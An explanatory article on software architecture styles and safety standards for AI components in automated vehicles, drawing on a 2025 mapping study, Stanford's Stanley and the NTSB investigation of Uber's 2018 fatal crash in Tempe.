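# Software architecture styles for AI in autonomous vehicles and mobility systems

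## Architectural styles, AI components and the terms of vehicle safety

Software architecture is the way a program is divided into parts and the rules those parts follow to exchange data. An architectural style is a way of dividing programs that recurs across many unrelated systems, such as stacking the parts in layers or letting all of them read and write one shared store. Automated vehicles range from family cars that brake by themselves in an emergency to driverless taxis. Their software includes AI components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on recorded data. The usual example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image.

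Because these vehicles can injure people, the maker needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ISO vocabulary *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines an architecture as a representation of building blocks, boundaries and interfaces that includes the allocation of requirements to the blocks. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the software in each block meets the safety requirements allocated to it.

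### From camera image to brake command

Suppose a person steps off the kerb ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. Sensing comes first, with the camera delivering a grid of pixels and radar or lidar (a laser scanner) returning distances. Perception turns these readings into a description of the surroundings. A detector marks a region of the image as "pedestrian" with a confidence score, a tracker links detections in successive images to estimate speed and direction, and a fusion step combines the result with the measured distance. Prediction then estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning compares those paths with the car's own and computes a new trajectory, here one that ends in a stop. Control converts the trajectory into a braking request many times a second, and the brakes carry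 it out.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially this chain and places most current AI work in object detection, object tracking and the prediction of other road users. Control more often relies on conventional feedback methods, so a typical vehicle combines learned and hand-written parts in the same chain. The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single learned model that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands without separately built stages. Ullrich and colleagues object that this design lacks intermediate points at which engineers could validate or interpret what the software is doing.

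Hand-offs between components add delay and can lose information. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres every second and needs about 12 metres to stop under firm braking at 8 m/s². Each tenth of a second that components spend waiting for one another adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Once the detector has reduced an image to a list of objects, later stages cannot respond to a pedestrian missing from that list unless another sensor or a separate path supplies the detection.

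### The same task in six styles

In a layered design, each layer relies on the layer below it and serves the one above. *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) derives such a hierarchy from SAE J3016, the standard classification of driving automation. Strategic functions choose the route, tactical functions plan manoeuvres, and operational functions control the steering and brakes. When the vehicle must stop for a pedestrian, the tactical layer plans the stop and the operational layer performs it. The strategic layer, at the top, has no direct access to the brakes.

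In a component design, an integrator connects units that have hidden internals and declared inputs and outputs. For example, a pedestrian detector takes images as input and outputs a list of objects, and a developer can replace the neural network inside it without changing the braking software. AUTOSAR, the industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, applies this rule strictly. Its software components can communicate only through a common runtime environment, so one component cannot call another's internal functions (AUTOSAR, 2024).

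In a service-oriented design, components offer functions under published contracts, and other components use them over a network, often finding them at runtime. For example, a pedestrian detection service publishes a list of objects. Emergency braking subscribes to the list, and a dashboard warning or data recorder can also subscribe without requiring a rebuild of the detector.

A microservice design divides the same job into smaller processes. Image preparation, detection, tracking and the calculation of time to collision each run separately, with their own data. The team responsible for tracking can install a new tracker without changing the other processes.

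The modules in a blackboard design communicate only through a shared store, reading from it and writing their findings back. For example, the detector posts a possible pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a lidar module raises the confidence of that entry, and a prediction module adds a likely path. The planner uses whatever the store holds when it runs. This suits evidence that arrives in no fixed order, but any module with permission to change an entry can also corrupt it for the others.

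A microkernel design, in the sense used for application software, has a small core that loads and connects plug-ins. The detector, the predictor and the planner are all plug-ins. The core passes the camera image to the detector and the object list to the predictor. Developers can change the detector without changing the core.

O'Reilly's *Just Enough Microservices* classes microservices as one opinionated type of service-oriented architecture. The two styles differ by degree in size, deployment and data. A service in a car might cover the whole of perception, whereas a microservice would more likely hold only the tracker. *helyOS* (2022), which describes a control system for automated vehicles in closed areas, notes that even well-modularised automotive code usually ends up linked or compiled into one application, so changing one module means building and installing the whole application.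 By contrast, James Lewis and Martin Fowler, in *Microservices* (2014), make independent deployment and decentralised control of data central to the style. In the braking example, the tracker alone would own its record of past positions, and other parts would have to request it. A broader service-oriented design may well let several services share one database.

Deploying a component independently does not ensure that the result is safe. For example, a new detector can keep the same interface and still send different objects to the braking function. Microservices also replace function calls inside a program with messages between processes, and each message adds some delay. Lotz and Vogelsang (2019), in *Microservice Architectures for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, judged the style feasible for a complex assistance function, provided that developers follow its principles carefully.

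In operating systems, "microkernel" means something different from the plug-in style. It is a kernel that does only a few privileged jobs, such as sharing out processor time, protecting memory and passing messages, while device drivers and file systems run as ordinary processes outside it. A crash in the detector's process need not disturb the process that issues brake requests, because the kernel keeps their memory apart. A plug-in core does not give this protection by itself. If it loads the detector into its own process, a stray write in the detector can destroy the core's data. *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms* uses "separation in space and time" to mean both protected memory and protection against one program blocking another or taking its processor time, which is what a safety engineer wants here.

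Real vehicles mix these styles. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) describes the Classic Platform as a stack of layers from the microcontroller up to the applications, with a top layer made of components. AUTOSAR's newer Adaptive Platform is also layered, and its layers include services. A car that uses both platforms is layered, component-based and service-oriented at once, so a style label is informative only if the reader knows which part of the software it describes.

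A safety pattern is an arrangement of a few parts that guards against a particular danger. It can be used within any architectural style, which is the general form of a system. Redundancy is a safety pattern that provides a second way to brake if the first fails. An assessor cannot tell whether a car has this protection from knowing only that it is "service-oriented". Another pattern is the doer/checker arrangement, in which one part proposes an action and a separate part accepts or rejects it. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (2023) catalogues a simple pattern that could protect an AI component, in which a set of rules supplies fixed outputs for specified inputs. In *Toward Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Embedded Automotive Systems*, Blazevic, Veledar and colleagues (2024) look to patterns of this general kind as a way to bring AI into safety-critical vehicle functions.

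### What makes an AI component hard to assure

Dividing the software is attractive because engineers might then assure it piece by piece. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fixed interfaces between services let developers secure each service independently and later update one without securing the entire system again, provided that each service performs according to its specification. This condition is demanding but clear for a brake controller, but it is much less clear what it means for a pedestrian detector.

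Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Developers can require a detector to find every pedestrian within 50 metres, but that requirement doesn't specify how to treat a child half hidden by a parked van, a person carrying a mattress, or a reflection in a shop window. Training examples fill this gap, but only for the cases someone thought to collect. Stages after perception are also hard to specify. Ullrich and colleagues compare a motorway lane beside a traffic jam with a street outside a school where a bus is waiting. Perception reports similar free space in both scenes, but a careful driver would slow down at the school and would want to know whether it was a holiday. The mapping study *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* lists specifying and validating requirements among the open challenges for AI in general.

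Errors in a learned component are also statistical, and they tend to repeat from one image to the next. A person in dark clothing against a dark wall looks almost the same in consecutive images, so a network that misses her once will probably miss her again. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 99 per cent of test images, ten misses in a row are therefore far more likely than the one in 10²⁰ chance they would have if misses were independent. The average detection rate is a poor guide to how often the car will fail to brake, and it holds only for streets, weather and people resembling those in the test data.

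Retraining can also change a network's behaviour unintentionally. When developers add night-time images and train the network again, parameters can change throughout it, and its performance on daytime cyclists may shift. Changes to conventional software can have unwanted side effects too, but an engineer can inspect the altered lines and trace what depends on them. Engineers cannot trace the effects of changed network weights in the same way, so new evidence has to come mainly from testing, including tests of abilities that the developers did not intend to alter.

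These problems grow when modules depend on one another in both directions. What the pedestrian is predicted to do depends partly on whether the car slows down, and the plan to slow down depends on that prediction. Ullrich and colleagues warn that module-by-module assurance reaches its limits in such loops, because every value that crosses an interface can be permissible while the circular reasoning as a whole produces bad behaviour. I think this is the most serious difficulty for anyone hoping to assure the system module by module, since better testing of the individual modules would not remove it.

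### Faults, insufficiencies and three ISO documents

A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian because something in it broke, or because everything worked as designed but did not perform well enough. Automotive standards treat these cases separately.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether from random hardware failures or from systematic failures such as programming mistakes. The standard applies if a memory error deletes a pedestrian from the object list, or if a coding error drops the message to the brakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a function performs when nothing is broken.

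ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as the omission of an unusual road sign, from a performance insufficiency, a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025) describes a similar real accident, in which a robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian and investigators found neither a hardware nor a software failure behind it.

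The boundary between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault, but separates the two because ISO 26262 addresses deviations from an intended function that is presumed safe. That presumption is in doubt for a learned detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It also includes guidance on retraining, revalidation and reapproval after a system has entered service. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Developers must instead construct an assurance argument for their own project, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement.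 ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so the text may soon change.

### ASIL, decomposition and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver or other person could avert it. Requirements that need only ordinary quality management are labelled QM, which is not an ASIL. Higher grades require more rigorous development and testing, so makers have a strong reason to confine ASIL D to as little software as possible.

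One way to do this is ASIL decomposition, which splits a requirement between independent elements so that each may be developed to a lower grade. Suppose engineers assign ASIL D to the requirement that the car must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear. They build one path that looks for obstacles with a camera, another that uses radar, and a small gate that passes the brake command only when both report an obstacle. Either path can prevent false braking by itself. *ASIL Decomposition* lists the splits allowed for an ASIL D requirement, including two requirements at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. Engineers write B(D) for a B requirement derived from a D one, to keep the original grade visible. The gate must still meet ASIL D, because a fault in it could defeat both paths.

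The argument depends entirely on the two paths being independent. If they share a power supply whose failure makes both report an obstacle, they have a common-cause failure, and the split has no benefit. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that when the elements are not sufficiently independent, each requirement inherits the initial ASIL.

The example also works for only one of the two hazards. The pedestrian is in danger if the car does not brake, and a gate that waits for both paths makes this more likely because one missed detection blocks the command. A gate that brakes when either path reports an obstacle protects the pedestrian better but causes more false braking. Two paths and a simple gate cannot provide redundancy against both hazards at once. Decomposition is also of limited use for AI components because a lower ASIL does not indicate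 how often a working neural network will fail to detect a person.

Freedom from interference concerns software that shares a computer. For example, the processor that issues the ASIL D brake request may also run a QM program that draws detected pedestrians on the dashboard. According to AUTOSAR, ISO 26262 requires developers either to build all the software to the highest ASIL present or to ensure that the lower-graded parts cannot interfere with the higher-graded ones. The dashboard program could interfere by overwriting the brake request in memory, holding the processor too long, or upsetting the order in which the braking software executes. Messages could also be corrupted or lost. AUTOSAR's countermeasures include memory partitions, timing monitors, checks on the sequence of execution, and protection of messages from sender to receiver. It warns that developers can still build unsafe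 systems with all of these mechanisms in place.

Freedom from interference is weaker than the independence that decomposition needs. According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, freedom from interference means that one element's failure cannot cascade to another and violate a safety goal, while independence also rules out dangerous common causes of failure. For example, the camera and radar paths could run in fully separated partitions and still lose power together.

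Both properties limit how failures spread, and architecture is good at providing them. However, the effects of a performance insufficiency can spread despite both. If the detector does not recognise a pedestrian, it sends an object list that omits her. The list arrives on time and in the correct format, so the partitions and message checks do not detect the error.

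## Which styles researchers use: the 2025 mapping study

Researchers who put AI components into vehicles expect architecture to help with safety, even though partitions and message checks cannot detect that an AI component has missed a pedestrian. In June 2025, Ramic and Kugele published a systematic mapping study of the designs these researchers choose, meaning that they gathered papers through a fixed search, sorted them into categories and counted them. They mainly asked how software architectures make AI-driven mobility systems safer. The study also covers aircraft, trains and spacecraft, but most of the papers they found concern cars.

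### From 1,639 search results to 38 papers

Ramic and Kugele searched three digital libraries for papers that combined terms for software architecture or design with terms for safety and AI. The search returned 1,639 results, or 1,520 without duplicates. They then voted on the papers in three rounds, cutting the set to 230 based on titles, 166 based on abstracts, and 141 based on full texts. Only 38 of those covered the research questions in enough detail to analyse.

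After each round they calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts the agreement two voters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the voters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had voted at random, saying yes as often as they actually did. The kappa scores were 0.70, 0.86 and 1.00. If each voter accepted about 15 per cent of the titles, roughly the share that survived, they would agree by chance on 74 per cent. The first score would then correspond to agreement on about 92 per cent, leaving some 120 titles in dispute. The perfect final score means less, because the voters kept voting until they agreed on everything.

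These scores concern only which papers to include. They don't show whether two readers would independently call the same design "layered", which affects the results much more. The preprint lists only the most cited of the 38 papers, and the full list is promised on acceptance, so readers can't repeat the labelling from the preprint alone.

### What the papers contain

Layered designs were the most common, usually with three or more layers. Microservices were also widespread. The remaining papers were spread fairly evenly over other styles, including service-oriented and component designs and a few rare ones, such as architectures built around edge servers (computers placed near the vehicle rather than in a distant data centre). Ramic and Kugele report that layered and service-oriented designs together account for more than a third of the papers, or at least 13 of 38. Layered designs therefore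 probably account for about a dozen papers, well short of a majority.

The mapping study counted safety patterns separately. The most popular was redundancy, in which two or more components do the same job. Some papers use identical copies and others use differently built ones. The difference matters for an AI component because two copies of one neural network give the same answer to the same image. A second copy therefore helps if a processor fails, but not if the network cannot recognise a pedestrian. Runtime monitoring was also common. A monitor watches the AI component while the vehicle is driving and triggers a safety mechanism when it detects a malfunction. Fewer papers used watchdogs, which react when a program stops responding, or hypervisors, which divide one computer into isolated virtual machines.

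Ramic and Kugele also matched styles to kinds of AI. Machine learning appeared mainly in microservice designs, end-to-end learning typically in component designs, and layers with nearly every kind of AI. The groups behind these pairings are small and poorly defined. Fifteen papers described their technology only as artificial intelligence and 13 as machine learning, while eight named deep neural networks, three named convolutional networks (the usual type for images) and two named reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Each of these labels can fall inside another, as Ramic and Kugele acknowledge, and many of the original papers were vague about the technology they used. The correlation between "machine learning" and microservices, for example, covers only about 13 papers and offers little guidance on where to put a pedestrian detector.

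Three of the ready-made frameworks in the sample were specifically automotive: AUTOSAR, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source platform OpenDLV. Other papers used a loop that lets software adapt while running by monitoring the system, analysing what it finds, planning a change and carrying it out.

Testing is the weakest part of this literature. More than half of the proposals had no validation or evaluation. The rest relied mostly on simulations and experiments rather than tests on the actual system, and only one application of deep networks had gone through an industrial case study. Just over a tenth of the papers used a formal or semi-formal notation for their architectures, more than half used informal boxes and arrows, and the rest used no notation. Informal diagrams are an obstacle to a safety case because an arrow from "detector" to "planner" might mean a function call inside one program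 or a message between two computers. An assessor needs to know which before working out whether a crash in the detector can reach the planner.

Other reviews found the same immaturity. *On architectural tactics for resource-constrained and safety-critical AI-based systems* (Kuhrmann and Decker, 2025) covered 217 publications and extracted 150 architectural tactics, or low-level design decisions that serve a quality such as safety. Most of the publications offering tactics were proposals, and few reported a long-term evaluation. *Software Architectures for Robotics Systems* (Ahmad and Babar, 2017) found a similar shortage in earlier work. It reviewed 56 robotics papers from 1991 to 2015 and found many simulations and controlled experiments but few evaluations of the architecture itself.

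### Does separating the AI make it safer?

Ramic and Kugele suggest that layered and service-oriented designs "likely" improve reliability and safety because they separate AI components from the rest of the system. They also argue that microservices let a learned function run independently of the main product, so teams can work in parallel, bring the product to market sooner and scale it more easily. These benefits of microservices are good for manufacturers but have little to do with the car's safety.

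Ramic and Kugele also note that spreading a task over many services makes it harder to collect training data. To improve a pedestrian detector, for example, developers might want the camera image, the detector's output, the tracker's later correction and the moment of braking, all with matching timestamps. In a microservice design, each of these may belong to a different service. Ramic and Kugele propose a monolithic architecture with central management, which makes it simpler to move data between layers, and they use this to explain why layers appear with nearly every kind of AI. But this explanation fits poorly with the safety argument. If layers are popular because data moves through them easily, their popularity isn't evidence that they keep AI components apart.

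The safety argument needs more than a boundary, since a boundary contains crashes but lets a plausible, incomplete object list through. A better claim would be that separation gives engineers a defined place to put a check. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026), which deals with driving services that run partly outside the vehicle, cites earlier work in support of this. According to that work, a properly designed orchestrator, the part that manages the services, can improve safety because engineers can analyse all the relevant interfaces against quality-of-service requirements. If a service violates its requirements, the system can change the configuration. For example, if the object list must arrive every tenth of a second, the orchestrator could respond to a late list by switching to another detector. Catching a missed pedestrian takes a different kind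 of check, with its own evidence about the road.

It is also doubtful that the style provides the boundary. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann et al., 2025) reviews 21 studies of vehicle computers that run software with different safety requirements side by side. In those studies, isolation came mainly from the underlying platform, through processor cores reserved for particular software, memory partitions, and hypervisors running directly on the hardware. Developers often package applications in containers, which are lighter than virtual machines, but in cars they usually run on a hypervisor that supplies the strong isolation. The study in the review that recommends microservices does so because they make software easier to change and quicker to release.

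Mauser and colleagues describe a general move from communication that engineers configure in advance, signal by signal, to services. This makes later updates easier but introduces uncertainty about when messages arrive. Engineers can manage the uncertainty, for instance with network equipment that reserves fixed time slots for important traffic, but a safety case has to account for this extra equipment.

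Kukulicic, Samardzic and colleagues, in *Automotive Service-oriented Architectures*, offer the most direct evidence on how researchers regard services in cars. They selected 28 studies from 341. The most commonly recognised benefit in these studies was functional suitability, roughly how well the software provides the functions people need. The challenges addressed most were security, safety and reliability. This suggests that researchers in this area think safety still needs work after they choose services, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing services is itself a safety measure. It doesn't show that services are unsafe, since people also write about safety because it matters.

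These counts can't show which style is safer. Layers are among the most common styles in all kinds of software, so they would probably top the list even if they did nothing for safety. A proper test would put the same detector into two architectures, expose both to the same faults and traffic, and compare how often each became unsafe. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses a probabilistic model of a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision, and compares four designs by how likely the car is to remain working, stop safely or end up in an unsafe state. But the designs differ in how they arrange redundant channels and checkers, and engineers could build any of them with layers or with services, so the results don't show which style is safer.

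### Other rankings, and why they disagree

Ullrich and colleagues describe the state of the art in automated driving as predominantly modular and service-oriented, which appears to contradict a ranking with layers at the top. *ROSA*, a 2025 paper on robots that adapt their own software, identifies component-based frameworks and layered architectures as the two main trends. Ahmad and Babar describe robotics research as moving from object-oriented designs (programs built from units that bundle data with the code acting on it) to components and then to services. On their account, which styles rank highest would depend on the years a study covered.

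Much of the disagreement comes from authors labelling different parts of the system. Ahmad and Babar describe robot software as an application layer that uses a control layer of hardware drivers, but they study only the application layer, so a service-oriented robot in their review is also a layered one. *Architectural modelling for robotics* finds that layers are a common theme in the architectures it surveys, and that the parts can be mapped onto layers even where the designers never mentioned them. Several of the layered designs have a bottom layer made of services. The same survey finds that no particular pattern is widely used and that projects tend to establish their own.

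If nearly any design can be redrawn as layers, a high count for layers partly reflects how people choose to draw designs. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act on the physical world, uses four layers as a tool for analysis and presents them as neither the only possible division nor a universally superior one. Serban and colleagues' hierarchy of route, manoeuvre and control could also describe a car whose functions communicate entirely through services.

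Ramic and Kugele allowed a paper to fall into more than one category, sensibly, since real vehicles mix styles, so their ranking does not divide the field into competing groups. The ranking is better evidence of the terms researchers use than of engineering choices. The most useful trend in the other reviews is that vehicle software is moving towards communication through services, whatever layers surround them.

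### The gap around end-to-end models

The finding about end-to-end learning is the hardest to accept as stated. Ramic and Kugele say that such systems typically use a component architecture. In the one they describe, lidar data passes to other components for feature extraction, including object detection. A central component then builds a model of the surroundings, which the system uses to choose the best action. But this design has separate stages for perception and planning. A strictly end-to-end model has no such stages, so it would have no object list to pass between components. The systems in the papers behind this finding may contain many learned components, but an engineer can't learn from the description how to fit a single model that does the whole job into an architecture.

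The study also had few papers to draw on, and it identifies end-to-end and reinforcement learning as research gaps. The age of the sample makes this worse. The earliest of the 38 papers dates from 2005, and the study counts about one publication every five years for the next 15 years. Nearly 90 per cent of the papers come from a surge that began in 2019 and was especially strong in 2020, before companies such as Waymo and NVIDIA brought large driving models into service.

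The argument for segregation changes for these newer systems. In a modular car, engineers can put a boundary around the pedestrian detector and compare its output with radar before the planner uses it. When a single model turns camera images directly into a path, the natural place for the boundary is around the whole model. A checker outside it receives the proposed path and must use its own perception of the road to determine whether the car would hit someone.

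## Layered design: Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

Layers are usually recommended because they separate an AI component from the software that commands the brakes, but the interface between two layers also limits the information that can reach the brakes. Stanley, which won a driverless desert race in 2005, is mostly an example of the benefits of layering, and the drawbacks are clearer in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

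### Stanley's six layers

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team converted for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave desert organised by the US military's research agency. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) divide its roughly 30 software modules into six layers. The sensor interface layer time-stamped every reading from the lasers, the camera and the positioning equipment. The perception layer turned the readings into maps of the ground ahead and estimates of the car's own position and speed. The control layer chose a path and calculated steering, throttle and brake commands, and the vehicle interface layer sent these to the hardware. The other two layers held the user interface and shared services, such as logging data and restarting crashed modules.

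The main product that perception passed to control was a grid in which each cell was occupied, free or unknown. At first, the software marked a cell as occupied if two nearby laser readings differed in height by more than a set amount. This worked badly, because an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could create a phantom obstacle big enough to force it off the road. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two readings, and replaced the rule with a probabilistic test:

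P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the critical height difference and α is a confidence threshold. In the model, the uncertainty in the height difference grows with the time between readings. After the team tuned the test on recordings of human driving, the share of drivable ground that the map wrongly showed as obstacles fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

The path planner received only the label, so it could not distinguish a cell that had barely passed the test from one that contained an obvious boulder. It also treated unknown cells as drivable so that Stanley would not swerve around puddles and unmapped spots. This was reasonable in an empty desert but would be a poor choice on a city street.

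Stanley's camera software learned while the car was driving. The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for driving at 25 mph (40 km/h). To let the car go faster, the software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had just found drivable and looked for similar ground further away, often as far as 70 metres. Colours also change on flat ground, so the team did not let the camera map influence steering. If the map showed no drivable corridor for the next 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph.

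This example shows most of the benefits of layers for an AI component. Because the interface was stable, the team could try two learning methods for the same job and test them separately on data from the previous year's course. Neither was clearly better, and on mountain roads both recognised only about 55 per cent of the drivable ground beyond 50 metres. A simple rule in the next layer still made this weak component useful. Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later without it, possibly behind a rival.

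The rule protected Stanley from only one kind of error. When the camera software failed to recognise drivable ground, Stanley only lost time. If the software had marked an obstacle as drivable, Stanley could have approached it too fast for the lasers to detect it in time.

Errors also passed from layer to layer. The laser data stalled 17 times during the race, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, which gave the readings inaccurate time stamps and created phantom obstacles in the map. Stanley swerved noticeably in four of these cases, and once drove briefly on the bank beside the road. The planner was working correctly each time, but the "occupied" label in the map did not show that the data behind it was faulty.

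### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Stanley could not drive in traffic, and the race did not require it to. A car in a city has to predict where other road users will go, which takes more than a map of occupied cells.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras to the car. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The report's timeline, based on data from the car, is below.

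| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
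| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the steering wheel |

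The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed from 45 mph only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, which recorded where the sensors had already detected it. The class determined the object's likely goal. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and started a new tracking history. Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right across the car's path, but each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

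Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough to correct the prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian's classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some of that history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. The lost history and the assumption that an object's class determines where it is going were separate weaknesses that reinforced each other in this crash.

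The NTSB also gives two different explanations of why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its account of the crash data attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not account for. Its analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians in such places but would not assign them the goal of crossing. The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. According to the description of the design, the software could use the observed speed of someone away from a crosswalk to predict a crossing path if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

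### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the danger remained after the second was up, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

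The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Police tests found that it could decelerate at about 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres. The limit on build-up was even more restrictive, because the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking and had only 1.2 seconds left. If the car had started braking immediately under both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

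### How layered was Uber's software?

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning, followed by the emergency rules that determined whether the vehicle could brake hard. The design is layered in that each stage relied on the result of the one before. The NTSB reports do not describe the processes, the messages between them or any rules about which module could call which. Uber's engineers could have built the same chain from components or services, so the crash is evidence about dividing driving into stages more than about any particular way of coding them.

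Robotics researchers had already identified the problem of lost tracking history in a more general form. Thrun and colleagues relate Stanley to an earlier three-layer robot architecture, which sorts functions by whether they use no stored knowledge, knowledge of the past or knowledge of the future. Serban and colleagues object that this model does not specify how, or whether, layers share that knowledge. In Tempe, the car had more than five seconds of observations, but the software discarded most of them just when they were needed for prediction.

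Other teams have had trouble at the same point in the chain. Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, describe a Mercedes with a layered architecture that drove itself about 100 km through German towns and villages in 2013. Its developers judged that it drove far worse than an attentive human. They thought one way to improve it was to make it better at interpreting traffic situations and predicting what other road users would do.

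The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Under ISO 21448, the poor classification was a performance insufficiency, and the failure to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks was an insufficiency of specification.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It had a much narrower task than Uber's software and did not depend on Uber's classification or path prediction. Serban and colleagues distinguish reactive functions, which respond quickly to simple inputs, from deliberative ones, which reason about a detailed model of the surroundings. Emergency braking is a good candidate for a reactive lower layer that can act even when the layers above it have modeled the scene incorrectly.

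City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The car thus lacked an arbiter, the part that decides which channel's output reaches the brakes.

Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety left on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

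These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the car's forward cameras recorded a dark scene in which Herzberg became visible only about two seconds before impact. The car would also have begun to brake at almost exactly 43 mph, City Safety's stated limit for pedestrians. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, give the simulation some support. They recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

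In the simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Its advantage came largely from braking hard immediately. An independent lower layer can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't detect an emergency much sooner than the main software, provided that it is allowed to act.

A backup safety system does not have to be completely independent. City Safety used the same brakes as Uber's software, so a brake failure would have disabled both. It would also have produced false alarms of its own. But it did not share the weaknesses that contributed to the Tempe crash.

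### Causes outside the software

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid the crash.

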